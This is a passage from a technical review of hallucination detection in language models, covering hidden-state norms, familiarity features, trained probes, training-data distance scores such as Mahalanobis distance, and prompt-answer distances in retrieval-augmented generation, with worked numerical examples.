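Cheang and colleagues attribute the gap to popularity. They cite Kang and colleagues for the claim that entities seen more often in training have larger norms, but Kang and colleagues measured norms only in image networks, so the evidence for language models comes from Cheang and colleagues' own data. They divided people into three groups by the average monthly views of each person's Wikipedia page, a stand-in for how often the training text mentions that person.

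For the least-viewed people, 5% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers were right, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated ones. For the most-viewed people, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Errors are about half as common for the most-viewed people, but 29% of them are associated (14 of 48), compared with about 1% for the least-viewed (1 of 95). A detector based on familiarity would therefore miss a larger share of the errors about famous people, whom users are likely to ask about.

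Popularity is also a poor guide to whether a model knows a particular fact about someone, because a famous person can have a little-known mother. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 factual relations, such as a country's largest city, in OLMo and GPT-J, whose training data is public. For each relation, they tried to approximate the model's computation with one linear map from the subject's hidden state to the final hidden state that produces the answer. They tested each map by using it to edit the subject's hidden state and checking whether the model's answer changed as intended.

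The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and the answer appeared together in training, and at 0.66 with how often the subject appeared overall. Maps worked almost perfectly once the average subject-answer pair in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B.

These results concern how simply the model maps one vector to another and don't involve the norm. They do show that hidden states are affected by how often a fact appears in training, as well as how often a name does. But Merullo and colleagues count every time the two terms appear close together in the training text, regardless of what the text says about them. "Obama" and "Chicago" would have a high count, and this is the kind of association that produces the wrong birthplace.

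### How well probes separate the two kinds of error

Cheang and colleagues then tested several detectors, each on one kind of hallucination at a time. They trained three types of probe on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 hallucinations, and tested them on 200 of each. They repeated this with five random splits of the data. For comparison, they also tested the probability that the model gave its answer and the person's popularity. The results for LLaMA-3-8B were:

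| Signal | AUROC, associated | AUROC, unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

For Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.63 on associated hallucinations and 0.92 on unassociated ones. A check that sampled five answers and measured their agreement also did worse on associated hallucinations in LLaMA-3-8B, with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.84 on unassociated ones.

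None of these figures measures how well the norm alone works. Cheang and colleagues normalised the features before training the probes. This removed the norm altogether if it scaled every vector to the same length, but could have left some information about length if it standardised each entry across examples. Either way, a probe that weighs thousands of entries separately can use much more information than the length alone provides, so the 0.91 for hidden states at the name does not show that their norms would do nearly as well.

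At one cut-off, a detector in these tests caught 87% of unassociated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7.5% of right answers. For associated hallucinations, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of right answers at the same cut-off.

An overall score can hide this weakness because unassociated hallucinations are so much more common. Imagine a signal that ranks every right answer above every unassociated hallucination but can only guess between right answers and associated ones. On the 8,787 errors that LLaMA-3-8B made, its AUROC would be

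$$\frac{7{,}381 \times 1 + 1{,}406 \times 0.5}{8{,}787} = 0.92$$

Once the model is familiar with the person, the signal contains no information about truth, yet it would look like an excellent truth detector. A filter built on it would pass 4,912 answers, of which 3,506, or 71%, would be right. That is up from 29% without a filter, but more than a quarter of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

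The directions of the last-token vectors fit the same explanation. In early layers of LLaMA-3-8B, the vectors within each category are almost parallel, with cosine similarities of about 0.9. By layer 25, the similarity has fallen to about 0.2 for right answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues suggest that information about a familiar person moves each vector in a different direction, while the vectors for unfamiliar people still reflect the shared template. The silhouette coefficient measures how cleanly two groups separate (1 is best, and values near 0 mean overlap). It was 0.40 for unassociated hallucinations against right answers and 0.002 for associated ones.

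### How far the labels decide the result

Right answers and associated hallucinations are similar partly because of how Cheang and colleagues defined the categories. They counted a wrong answer as an associated hallucination only if it depended on attention to the name at least as much as an average right answer did. As they acknowledge, it is therefore unsurprising that the two groups depend on the name to a similar degree.

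They present a further test as independent evidence, in which corrupting the name's hidden states strongly changes the output in both groups. But those hidden states can affect the last token only through attention, so this test largely examines the same route again. The definition probably also selects confident answers, because blocking the name can greatly change a sharply peaked prediction, whereas a prediction already spread over many names has less room to change. This may partly explain the near-chance result for answer probability.

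The labels did not depend on the norm, so the ratio near 1 for associated hallucinations is an independent finding. The exact share of associated hallucinations is less certain, because a different cut-off would move many wrong answers from one group to the other. The current cut-off is an average over right answers, some of which must fall below it.

### Teaching a model to refuse

If hidden states mainly reveal familiarity, then training a model to refuse questions should teach it to refuse those about unfamiliar names. Cheang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning one version of LLaMA-3-8B on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, with each answer replaced by a refusal, and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. On new prompts, this version refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations and 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of prompts that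 the original model had answered correctly. For people the model was familiar with, it refused about as often whether its original answer was right or wrong.

Another version, trained on associated hallucinations instead, refused only 33% of new prompts of that kind and 23.5% of those from the unassociated group. Its training made only one pass over the data and adjusted a small set of added weights. A longer run might do better on associated hallucinations, but memorising which answers to refuse would not help with questions about people outside the training set.

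### Concentrated activity instead of large activity

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compares how familiarity and accuracy on the same names change with model size. It uses Polish language models from the Bielik family, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. It covers athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure but real and 42 invented names in each category. Most prompts have the form "Who is [name]? Answer in one sentence", in Polish, and the study takes its measurement at the last token of the prompt.

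The study does not measure the hidden state. It looks at the internal activations of a feed-forward block, one value for each of its neurons, and asks whether a few neurons account for most of the activity. If a is the list of activations, each neuron's share is

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

and two summaries of those shares are

$$\text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

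IPR, the inverse participation ratio, is high when a few neurons dominate. S, which Brzezinka calls spectral entropy, is high when the activity is spread out.

Neither the IPR nor the entropy depends on the length of the vector. Doubling every activation multiplies the numerator and denominator of each share by four, which leaves the share unchanged. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have different norms, but both have shares of 0.36 and 0.64, an IPR of 0.54 and an entropy of 0.65. The vector (5, 0) has the same norm as (3, 4), but its IPR is 1 and its entropy is 0. Before computing the shares, Brzezinka also clips the largest 1% of activations so that a few massive ones don't dominate. The clipping threshold scales with the activations, so the measures still don't depend on length. Although they are related to the norm, evidence for them is therefore not evidence for the norm.

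For athletes, the better of the two measures gave these AUROCs. The last two columns show how many of the 42 famous athletes each model described correctly in all five sampled answers:

| Model size | Famous vs invented | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented | Correct, strict judge | Correct, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 2 | 16 |
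| 7 billion | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 19 | 33 |

The familiarity signal is nearly perfect even in the smallest model, although under the strict judge there was no famous athlete whom that model described correctly in all five attempts. The strict judge counted answers cut off by the length limit as wrong, but accuracy also rose steeply with model size under the lenient judge. Brzezinka writes that the models recognized the familiar athletes but still invented achievements for them, such as a world title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

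The comparison between famous and obscure names matters most, because both groups are real. The number of tokens in a name separates them with an AUROC of up to 0.69, compared with 0.97 or more for the measures. A pure familiarity signal should not distinguish obscure names from invented ones, yet the AUROCs for that comparison range from 0.70 to 0.82. Some of the signal therefore seems to reflect how the names look, or partial familiarity with the obscure ones.

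Choosing the best of many layers can also produce a high AUROC by chance. Brzezinka shuffled the famous and invented labels 10,000 times, choosing the best layer and measure each time, and one shuffle in twenty reached about 0.70. The real results are far higher, and they stayed between 0.93 and 0.97 when half of the names were used to choose the layer and measure and the other half to test them. However, Brzezinka reports each AUROC in whichever direction puts it above 0.5. The measures themselves require no training, but a working detector would need labelled examples to choose the layer, measure and direction. The results also depend on details of the calculation. In the smallest model, clipping the top 5% of activations instead of 1% reduced the AUROC for entropy at the best layer from about 0.94 to 0.51.

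### Familiar names and wrong answers in Bielik

Brzezinka tested whether concentration also tracks accuracy by comparing the famous athletes a model described correctly with those it got wrong. Eight of these comparisons had at least eight athletes on each side. In each of the eight, the best concentration score across all layers was between 0.68 and 0.78. With only 42 names, chance alone could produce much of that.

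In the 11-billion-parameter model, the best score was 0.68, slightly below the 0.70 from measuring the model's uncertainty about its first answer token. A trained probe scored 0.93 on that model, but the comparison included only nine athletes whom the model got wrong, and the probe's results for the other models were inconsistent. Brzezinka treats this result as only a hint of a signal for correctness.

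Brzezinka also argues that semantic entropy succeeds at judging correctness where concentration fails. This method samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how much they disagree. It scored 0.78 to 0.87 on all 126 athletes, including 84 who were obscure or invented. The model's answers about those 84 were nearly all wrong, so a signal of familiarity alone would also do well on this test. The weak concentration scores come from a harder test within the famous names, so we can't tell from these scores which method is better.

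The familiarity signal almost never led the Bielik models to refuse or hedge. In 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, they refused twice and hedged once. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it still allowed them. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused in all five samples for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the 42 invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. Its familiarity signal was weaker than Bielik's on average, so whether a model refuses depends heavily on its training, not only on how clearly its activations mark a name as unfamiliar.

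### Features that respond to unknown names

Earlier research had already found signs of familiarity in the direction of hidden states. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions d from a very large collection:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here b is a constant vector and each aⱼ is the strength of one direction, or feature. Most of the aⱼ are zero for any given token. Ferrando and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest.

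In the middle layers, some features responded almost only to known entities and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four entity types. In the 2-billion-parameter model, a feature for unknown entities responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", while a feature for known ones responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the unknown-entity feature was active for 53% of the titles and the known-entity feature for 6%.

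These features also affected the model's behavior. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction to the hidden states of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It refused much less often when they removed that direction from its weights. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly on average, but in one example it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a fictitious player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

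The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, but the changes seem to have come from the vectors' direction rather than their length. For comparison, ten other features, chosen at random, were added at the same strength. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature increased attention to the name significantly more than any of the ten did, and the unknown-entity feature reduced it significantly more than nine of them.

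This also helps explain how familiarity can be easy to detect along one direction of the hidden state but hard to see in its norm. Suppose a hidden state has length 200 and a feature adds 20 units at right angles to it. The feature is now clearly present, but the norm has risen by only half a percent, to $\sqrt{200^2 + 20^2}$, or about 201. Ordinary differences in norm between names could easily hide that change.

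Besides familiarity, Ferrando and colleagues looked for features in the chat model Gemma 2B that differed between questions the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong, leaving out refusals. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73 just before the answer began. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about undisclosed or unresolved matters, such as a fire that "remains under investigation". It may reflect uncertainty about the fact, but the wrong answers included some about unknown entities, so familiarity could account for some of the 0.73.

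### Changes in length between layers, and length within a plane

The change in hidden state from one layer to the next might carry information that the norm at one layer misses. The Chain-of-Embedding score uses the length of each step, $\|h_{i+1} - h_i\|$, and the angle between the two hidden states. Chain-of-Embedding found longer steps and smaller angles for correct answers. For example, a step from (3, 4) to (9, 12) has length 10 and an angle of zero, while a step from (3, 4) to (4, −3) has length 7.1 and an angle of 90 degrees. The first step is closer to the pattern found for correct answers.

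The length of a step is the size of the update that a layer adds, and one part of that update seems to track familiarity too. Cheang and colleagues measured the length of the vector that attention carries from the name to the last token. In the middle layers of LLaMA-3-8B, this length was large for both right answers and associated hallucinations, and smaller for unassociated hallucinations. This may help explain why Chain-of-Embedding barely separated correct statements from incorrect ones in the later re-examination, though that test did not sort errors by familiarity.

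Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, comes closer to scoring hidden states by length alone. Vicidomini gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", then found the directions in which the paired hidden states at the full stop differed most. The two leading directions define a plane, where each sentence has a coordinate x along the main direction and a second coordinate y. Its magnitude within the plane is $\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$.

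Position along the main direction separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.795 on CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements, and 0.656 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Magnitude scored only 0.560 on CounterFact, 0.558 on TruthfulQA and 0.543 on a mixture of the two. Magnitude also grew by almost the same amount across the layers, from 2.83 to 5.91 for true sentences and from 2.65 to 5.86 for false ones.

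Magnitude ignores sign, which explains much of this result. The main direction places true sentences on its positive side and false ones on its negative side, so a true sentence at (3, 1) and a false one at (−3, 1) are far apart but have the same magnitude, 3.16. Magnitude could separate the two groups only if one lay further from zero than the other, and Vicidomini found little sign of that. The result also covers only two directions of a hidden state with 1,536 entries, measured after the model had processed the whole statement. The norm of the full vector at the end of a question could behave differently.

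## How is distance from training data measured, and what does it predict?

Distance scores measure how far a prompt's vector lies from those of chosen examples, whereas a norm measures how far it lies from zero, which has no particular connection with what the model has learned. Distance scores take more preparation because someone has to choose the examples, compute their vectors and decide how to summarise them. Each of these choices can change which prompts count as familiar.

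### Centroid, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores

Suppose that the reference set has n examples with vectors x₁ to xₙ. The simplest score is the distance from a new vector x to the centroid μ:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad d_{\text{centroid}}(x) = \|x - \mu\|$$

This score treats a deviation of 3 the same way in every direction, even if the examples themselves vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. Mahalanobis distance corrects for that with the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together:

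$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^T, \qquad d^2_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x) = (x-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

If the entries are uncorrelated, the formula divides each entry's squared deviation by that entry's variance and adds up the results. Taking the square root at the end does not change the ranking.

A nearest-neighbour score has no centroid. It averages the distances from x to its k closest examples, the set N_k(x):

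$$d_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} d(x, x_i)$$

Here d can be Euclidean or cosine distance.

Four examples are enough to make the scores disagree. Place them at (6, 0), (−6, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). The centroid is (0, 0), the variance is 18 horizontally and 2 vertically, and the two entries are uncorrelated. The test points are P at (3, 0) and Q at (0, 3):

| Score | P | Q | Which looks more familiar |
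|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to centroid | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 0.5 | 4.5 | P |
| Distance to nearest example | 3 | 1 | Q |
| Average distance to 2 nearest | 3.30 | 3 | Q |
| Average distance to 3 nearest | 3.40 | 4.24 | P |

P and Q are both 3 units from the centroid, P horizontally and Q vertically. Mahalanobis distance puts P closer to the training data because the examples are spread more widely horizontally than vertically. Distance to the nearest example puts Q closer, because Q lies just beyond the example at (0, 2) while P sits in a gap. Using the three nearest examples puts P closer again, because only one example is near Q.

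The centroid itself is also the most familiar point possible under the first two scores, although no example lies within 2 units of it. Similarly, the centroid of a reference set of geography and medical questions would lie between the two groups, where there may be no real questions. One remedy is to compute a centroid for each group and use the distance to the closest one.

Mahalanobis distance also needs a lot of data. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, the covariance matrix contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers. A matrix estimated from 4,096 examples or fewer has no inverse, so the distance cannot be computed unless one simplifies the matrix or adds a small constant to its diagonal. A few hundred prompts are enough for a centroid or nearest-neighbour score.

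### What stands in for the training data

Ideally, the reference set would be the text the model was trained on. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that this is impractical for language models because companies often keep the text secret, it is too large to process even when public, and a small sample of something so varied is likely to be biased. Researchers therefore use substitutes, and the meaning of "close to the training data" depends on which one they use.

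The fine-tuning set is the easiest training data to obtain, because whoever fine-tuned the model has it. But it is a tiny part of what the model was trained on, so distance from it measures only how closely a question resembles the fine-tuning examples. If those examples are all medical, a question about the founder of a village will be far from them even if the model learned the village's history in pretraining.

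The reference set can also consist of prompts with known answers, as in Du's method. A small distance then means that a new prompt resembles questions that have answers. The researcher still has to ask the model those questions to check whether it can answer them. Without that check, a small distance only means that the new prompt looks like an ordinary question.

A sample of general text comes closest to the original idea, but it misses rare facts. If ten documents in a billion mention the village, a random sample of a million documents has only about a 1% chance of including any of them. Most of the sample would also be ordinary prose, so a question could seem distant just because it is phrased as a question.

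Even measuring distance to the full training text would not show whether the model knows the founder, because the nearest passage might describe a neighbouring village in almost the same words. For models with public training data, Merullo and colleagues could count how often a subject and an answer appeared together, which is more specific to a fact than the similarity of two passages.

### How vector length gets into Mahalanobis distance

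Mahalanobis distance can depend heavily on the norm, even though it is meant to correct for spread. Müller and Hein (2025) investigated this in *Mahalanobis++*, using image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They took each image's features from just before the output layer, computed a centroid for each of the 1,000 classes and used one covariance matrix for all classes. An image's score was its Mahalanobis distance to the closest centroid.

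This method assumes that the features of every class follow a bell curve with the same spread. Under that assumption, norms vary little in a space with many dimensions. For example, the norm of a vector with 1,024 independent entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1, is almost always close to 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. In most of the models that Müller and Hein examined in detail, norms varied far more than they would under the fitted bell curves, both within and between classes.

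A shared covariance matrix fits some classes badly when their spreads differ. Suppose that, along one direction, class A has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, while class B has an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 8. If the classes are equally large, their shared standard deviation is $\sqrt{(1+64)/2}$, or about 5.7. A vector at 0 is 10 standard deviations from class A's average when measured with class A's own standard deviation, but only about 1.75 when measured with the shared one. Its score is therefore in the normal range for class A, even though the vector is very unusual for that class.

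Müller and Hein found this pattern in a model called SwinV2-B. Images whose features had small norms looked familiar to the detector, and those with large norms looked unfamiliar, whether or not they belonged to the training classes. To test this effect, Müller and Hein rescaled the features of unfamiliar images without changing their direction. The detector caught every unfamiliar image when the features were twice their original length, but accepted all of them as familiar when the features were half their original length or replaced with zeros.

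This conflicts with Kang and colleagues' theory that unfamiliar inputs produce smaller features. If the theory holds for an unfamiliar input, its vector is short, so a detector based on the norm would flag it, but this version of Mahalanobis distance would score it as familiar.

Müller and Hein found that natural photographs of unfamiliar objects often had larger norms than ImageNet photographs, in models with and without extra pretraining, while artificial images such as noise tended to have smaller ones. They attribute earlier reports of small norms for unfamiliar images mostly to simple networks with very long training. Single-colour images may have small norms because they contain little for the network to respond to. A natural photograph of a new object can contain plenty, which may be why its norm can be large. Similarly, the noisy faces in Kang and colleagues' experiment had large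 norms when the noise resembled wrinkles.

A cut-off on the norm can't handle both cases. If the detector rejects short vectors, it accepts many of the unfamiliar photographs, and if it rejects long ones, it accepts the noise.

### What normalising changes

Müller and Hein's solution, which they call Mahalanobis++, is to divide every feature vector by its norm before computing the centroids, the covariance matrix and the distances:

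$$\hat{x} = \frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

The score then depends only on direction. Unlike cosine distance to a centroid, it still accounts for how much the examples vary in each direction.

They tested the change on 44 image models. They measured the false-positive rate, here the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its cut-off accepts 95% of familiar ones. The average rate over five collections of unfamiliar images fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Normalising helped in 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions came from a training method that already produced features with steady norms, so normalisation had little to correct. A nearest-neighbour detector that also used normalised features averaged 48.9%.

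The original, unnormalised score did surprisingly badly on noise and other simple artificial images. Of 17 types tested, it failed on 5 with one model, 10 with another and 14 with a third, where failure meant accepting more than about 10% of the images. The normalised score passed on all 17 types with all three models.

These results are for images, and it isn't clear how far they carry over to language models. The problem could be worse there, because a few tokens have enormous norms and would distort any covariance matrix that included them. But RMSNorm already removes most of the differences in length, so dividing its output by the norm would change little. Mahalanobis distances on hidden states are therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether the vectors were taken before or after RMSNorm.

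### Near and far unfamiliar inputs

Researchers on image classifiers distinguish near out-of-distribution inputs, such as photographs of new objects that resemble the training classes, from far ones, which differ from the training images more obviously. The five collections in Müller and Hein's test include both kinds. For SwinV2-B, the false-positive rates were:

| Collection | Kind | Without normalising | With normalising |
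|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 81.4% | 62.0% |
| NINCO | Near | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| Textures | Far | 41.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenImages-O | Far | 23.2% | 9.7% |
| iNaturalist | Far | 3.5% | 1.6% |

The same detector, at the same cut-off, accepted 1.6% of the images in one collection and 62% in another, so an average over all five collections would be a poor estimate of either rate. Across the 44 models, normalising reduced the average acceptance rate for near inputs from 62.5% to 52.9%, so even the normalised version accepted about half of them.

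An earlier variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, was meant to handle near inputs. It takes an image's distance to the closest class and subtracts its distance to the centre of all the training images. This is meant to cancel out features that vary across all images and so reveal nothing about the classes. On near inputs, it reduced the average false-positive rate from 62.5% to 58.8%. When Müller and Hein normalised the features, the advantage disappeared, with a rate of 53.3% for the relative version and 52.9% for the ordinary one. The variant also doesn't work with a single group of examples, such as one set of answerable prompts, because the two distances are then identical and their difference is always zero.

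A well-formed question about an invented village is close to a language model's training data, unlike a string of random letters. Results on nonsense or foreign-language prompts are therefore poor evidence about questions that look factual.

### Distance and what a trained confidence score follows

The most detailed test of distance in language models is in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026). The paper used distance to find out when a trained confidence score is reliable, rather than to predict directly whether an answer is right.

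The study trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (about 10,000 on scientific and other academic topics), MedMCQA (100,000 on medicine) and a set of 100,000 arithmetic problems. Accuracy on a question was the probability that the model, before this training, gave to the correct option. The training adjusted a small set of added weights and a probe on the final hidden state. The test questions came from categories left out of training entirely.

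Before training, the models' stated estimates barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of that gain could come from the change in how the estimates were read, since the earlier ones came from the models' words and the later ones from a probe.

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained scores with a second quantity, output consistency. If p is the model's probability distribution over M options and H(p) is its entropy, or how spread out it is, then

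$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 1 if the model always chooses the same option and 0 if it gives every option the same probability. It does not depend on which option is correct. A model that gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each has a consistency of 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

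The trained scores followed accuracy more closely than consistency on the arithmetic test, but followed consistency more closely on the scientific and medical tests. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the score correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and it was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. Scores from models trained on arithmetic also went back to following consistency when Yax and colleagues tested those models on science or medicine.

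One explanation is distance, because the arithmetic test problems were much closer to their training problems than, say, ophthalmology questions were to the rest of medicine. To check this for individual questions, Yax and colleagues embedded each question and its options with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a separate encoder. They then computed the average cosine distance from each test question to its 100 nearest training questions, and compared that with

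$$\Delta e = |\text{accuracy} - \text{confidence}| - |\text{consistency} - \text{confidence}|$$

If a question has a confidence score of 0.80, an accuracy of 0.30 and a consistency of 0.85, Δe is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. Δe is positive when the confidence score is closer to consistency and negative when it is closer to accuracy.

Δe rose with distance from the training data (correlation 0.49 across 38,581 test questions and five training sets). On questions near the training data, the models had apparently learned how well they did on that kind of question. Yax and colleagues compare this to an outside observer who has watched the model answer similar questions. On questions further away, the scores relied on how strongly the model favoured one option.

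With a correlation of 0.49, distance linearly accounts for about 24% of the variation in Δe, so most of the variation has other causes. Some of the relationship may also come from differences between the datasets, since the nearest pairs are those where the training examples came from the question's own dataset. The two quantities in Δe also aren't on quite the same scale. A model that guesses evenly among four options has an accuracy of 0.25 and a consistency of 0, so a confidence score of 0.25 matches its accuracy exactly but is too high for its consistency.

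Because the embeddings come from a separate encoder, each question has the same distance for all ten models. Yax and colleagues also averaged the results over the models before computing Δe. The finding therefore concerns types of question, not which facts a particular model has learned. Every question had a correct option, so the experiment does not show what happens when there is none. It does suggest that distance could be used as a warning that a high confidence score may only mean the model would give the same answer again.

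### Distance from the point where the answer would change

Liu and colleagues need no training data. They treat each step of generating an answer as a classification problem, with one class for every token in the vocabulary. An image classifier trained without zebras must still assign one of its labels to a picture of a zebra. They consider a language model's invented answer the same kind of error, so they borrow two methods for detecting unfamiliar images.

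One of these, fDBD, measures how far the final vector z would have to move before the model preferred another token. If A is the model's first choice, c is an alternative, and w and b are the output layer's weights and biases for each token, the distance is

$$D(z,c) = \frac{|(w_A - w_c)\cdot z + (b_A - b_c)|}{\|w_A - w_c\|}$$

The score divides this by the distance from z to the average vector in the training data, then averages the result over many alternatives and all the answer's tokens. The other method, NCI, measures how closely z points in the direction of A's weights. Small values of either score suggest the answer is wrong.

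Both formulas use the training average, which Liu and colleagues do not have. They replace it with the point where the output layer gives every token the same score. In Llama 3.2 3B, whose output layer has no biases, that point is the zero vector.

As a result, the scores for this model do not depend on the vector's length. For z = (4, 3), with weights (1, 0) for token A and (0, 1) for token B, the distance to the boundary is 1/√2, or 0.71. Dividing by the norm of z, which is 5, gives a score of 0.14. Doubling z to (8, 6) doubles both the distance, to 1.41, and the norm, to 10, so the score is still 0.14.

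The calculated point worked slightly better than real training data on CSQA, a test of common-sense reasoning. NCI had an AUROC of 0.66 with the calculated point and 0.63 with an average taken from CSQA's own training questions. This is only one dataset, but the result supports the concern that a convenient sample can be a poor replacement for the full training data.

On CSQA and two sets of math problems, fDBD scored between 0.69 and 0.78 with Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. Perplexity, which here reflects the average probability of the answer's tokens, scored between 0.62 and 0.73. These versions of fDBD used a separate set of questions to choose how many alternative tokens to include, but the choice made little difference.

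The scores measure how strongly the model favors its chosen tokens, which is a form of confidence, and a model can be confident in a wrong answer. They also require the answer, so they can't warn a user before the model replies. Liu and colleagues report that the scores' advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long, as the name of a village's founder would be.

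### Distances between answers

Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025), in *Hallucination Detection*, also measure answers instead of prompts, but compare them with other answers. They asked Llama 2 and Llama 3 the same 64 questions about events between September 2022 and September 2023. Llama 2's training data ended before this period and Llama 3's ended after it, so the researchers labelled every Llama 2 answer a hallucination and every Llama 3 answer genuine.

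They extracted keywords from each answer, turned them into a vector with BERT and computed Minkowski distances between the vectors:

$$d_p(x,y) = \left(\sum_{i}|x_i - y_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Minkowski distance with p = 2 is Euclidean distance. The distance from (0, 0) to (3, 4) is 5 for p = 2, 7 for p = 1 and about 13.9 for p = 0.5. A new answer was classified by measuring its distances to the labelled answers in each group and checking which group's typical distances were the better match.

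The best combination of settings classified 66% of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The other combinations scored between 47% and 63%. Because the best one was chosen after seeing the test results, 66% overstates how well it would do on new data. The test answers were also further replies to the same 64 questions, so the experiment does not show whether the method works on new questions.

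The labels are a more serious problem. All the answers labelled as hallucinations came from one model and all those labelled as genuine came from another, so a detector could succeed by recognising a model's style. Ricco and colleagues expected answers from the same model to lie closer together. They also acknowledge that some of Llama 3's answers may be wrong. A model that has seen text from the right period can still give a wrong answer to a question such as how cryptocurrencies performed that year.

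The statistical tests in the paper do not resolve this. Each model gave 16 answers to each question, for a total of 1,024 answers and 523,776 pairs. With so many distances, almost any difference between the groups will be statistically significant, including a difference in writing style.

### Distance between an answer and its source

In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The prompt is then the natural reference to compare the answer with. *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG* (Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues, 2025) compares the vectors of all the prompt's tokens with those of all the answer's tokens. This can detect differences in how the vectors are spread, which a comparison of two averages would miss.

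Their measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a function k(x, y) that is close to 1 for similar vectors and close to 0 for very different ones:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(\text{prompt}, \text{prompt})} + \overline{k(\text{answer}, \text{answer})} - 2\,\overline{k(\text{prompt}, \text{answer})}$$

The bars mark averages over pairs of tokens. If the average similarity is 0.8 within the prompt, 0.7 within the answer and 0.7 between the two, the result is 0.1. If the average similarity between prompt and answer falls to 0.5, the result rises to 0.5. A larger value suggests that the answer contains something the documents do not support.

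Oblovatny and colleagues take the vectors from individual attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, instead of from the full hidden state. They use labelled examples to choose up to six heads. They also convert each MMD value into a measure of how unlikely it would be if the prompt and answer came from the same distribution, which makes long and short texts easier to compare. The AUROCs were:

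| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| CoQA | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| MS MARCO | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| CNN/DM and recent news | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| XSum | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The paper also gives much higher figures for XSum, but these are identical to its SQuAD results for every method and are probably a copying error. The table uses the lower figures from the paper's follow-up tests.

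The method does best on SQuAD and CoQA, where GPT-4o labelled the answers. On MS MARCO and the news summaries, where people labelled them, it scores between 0.53 and 0.69. The lower scores could be due to the labels, the longer texts or the kinds of error.

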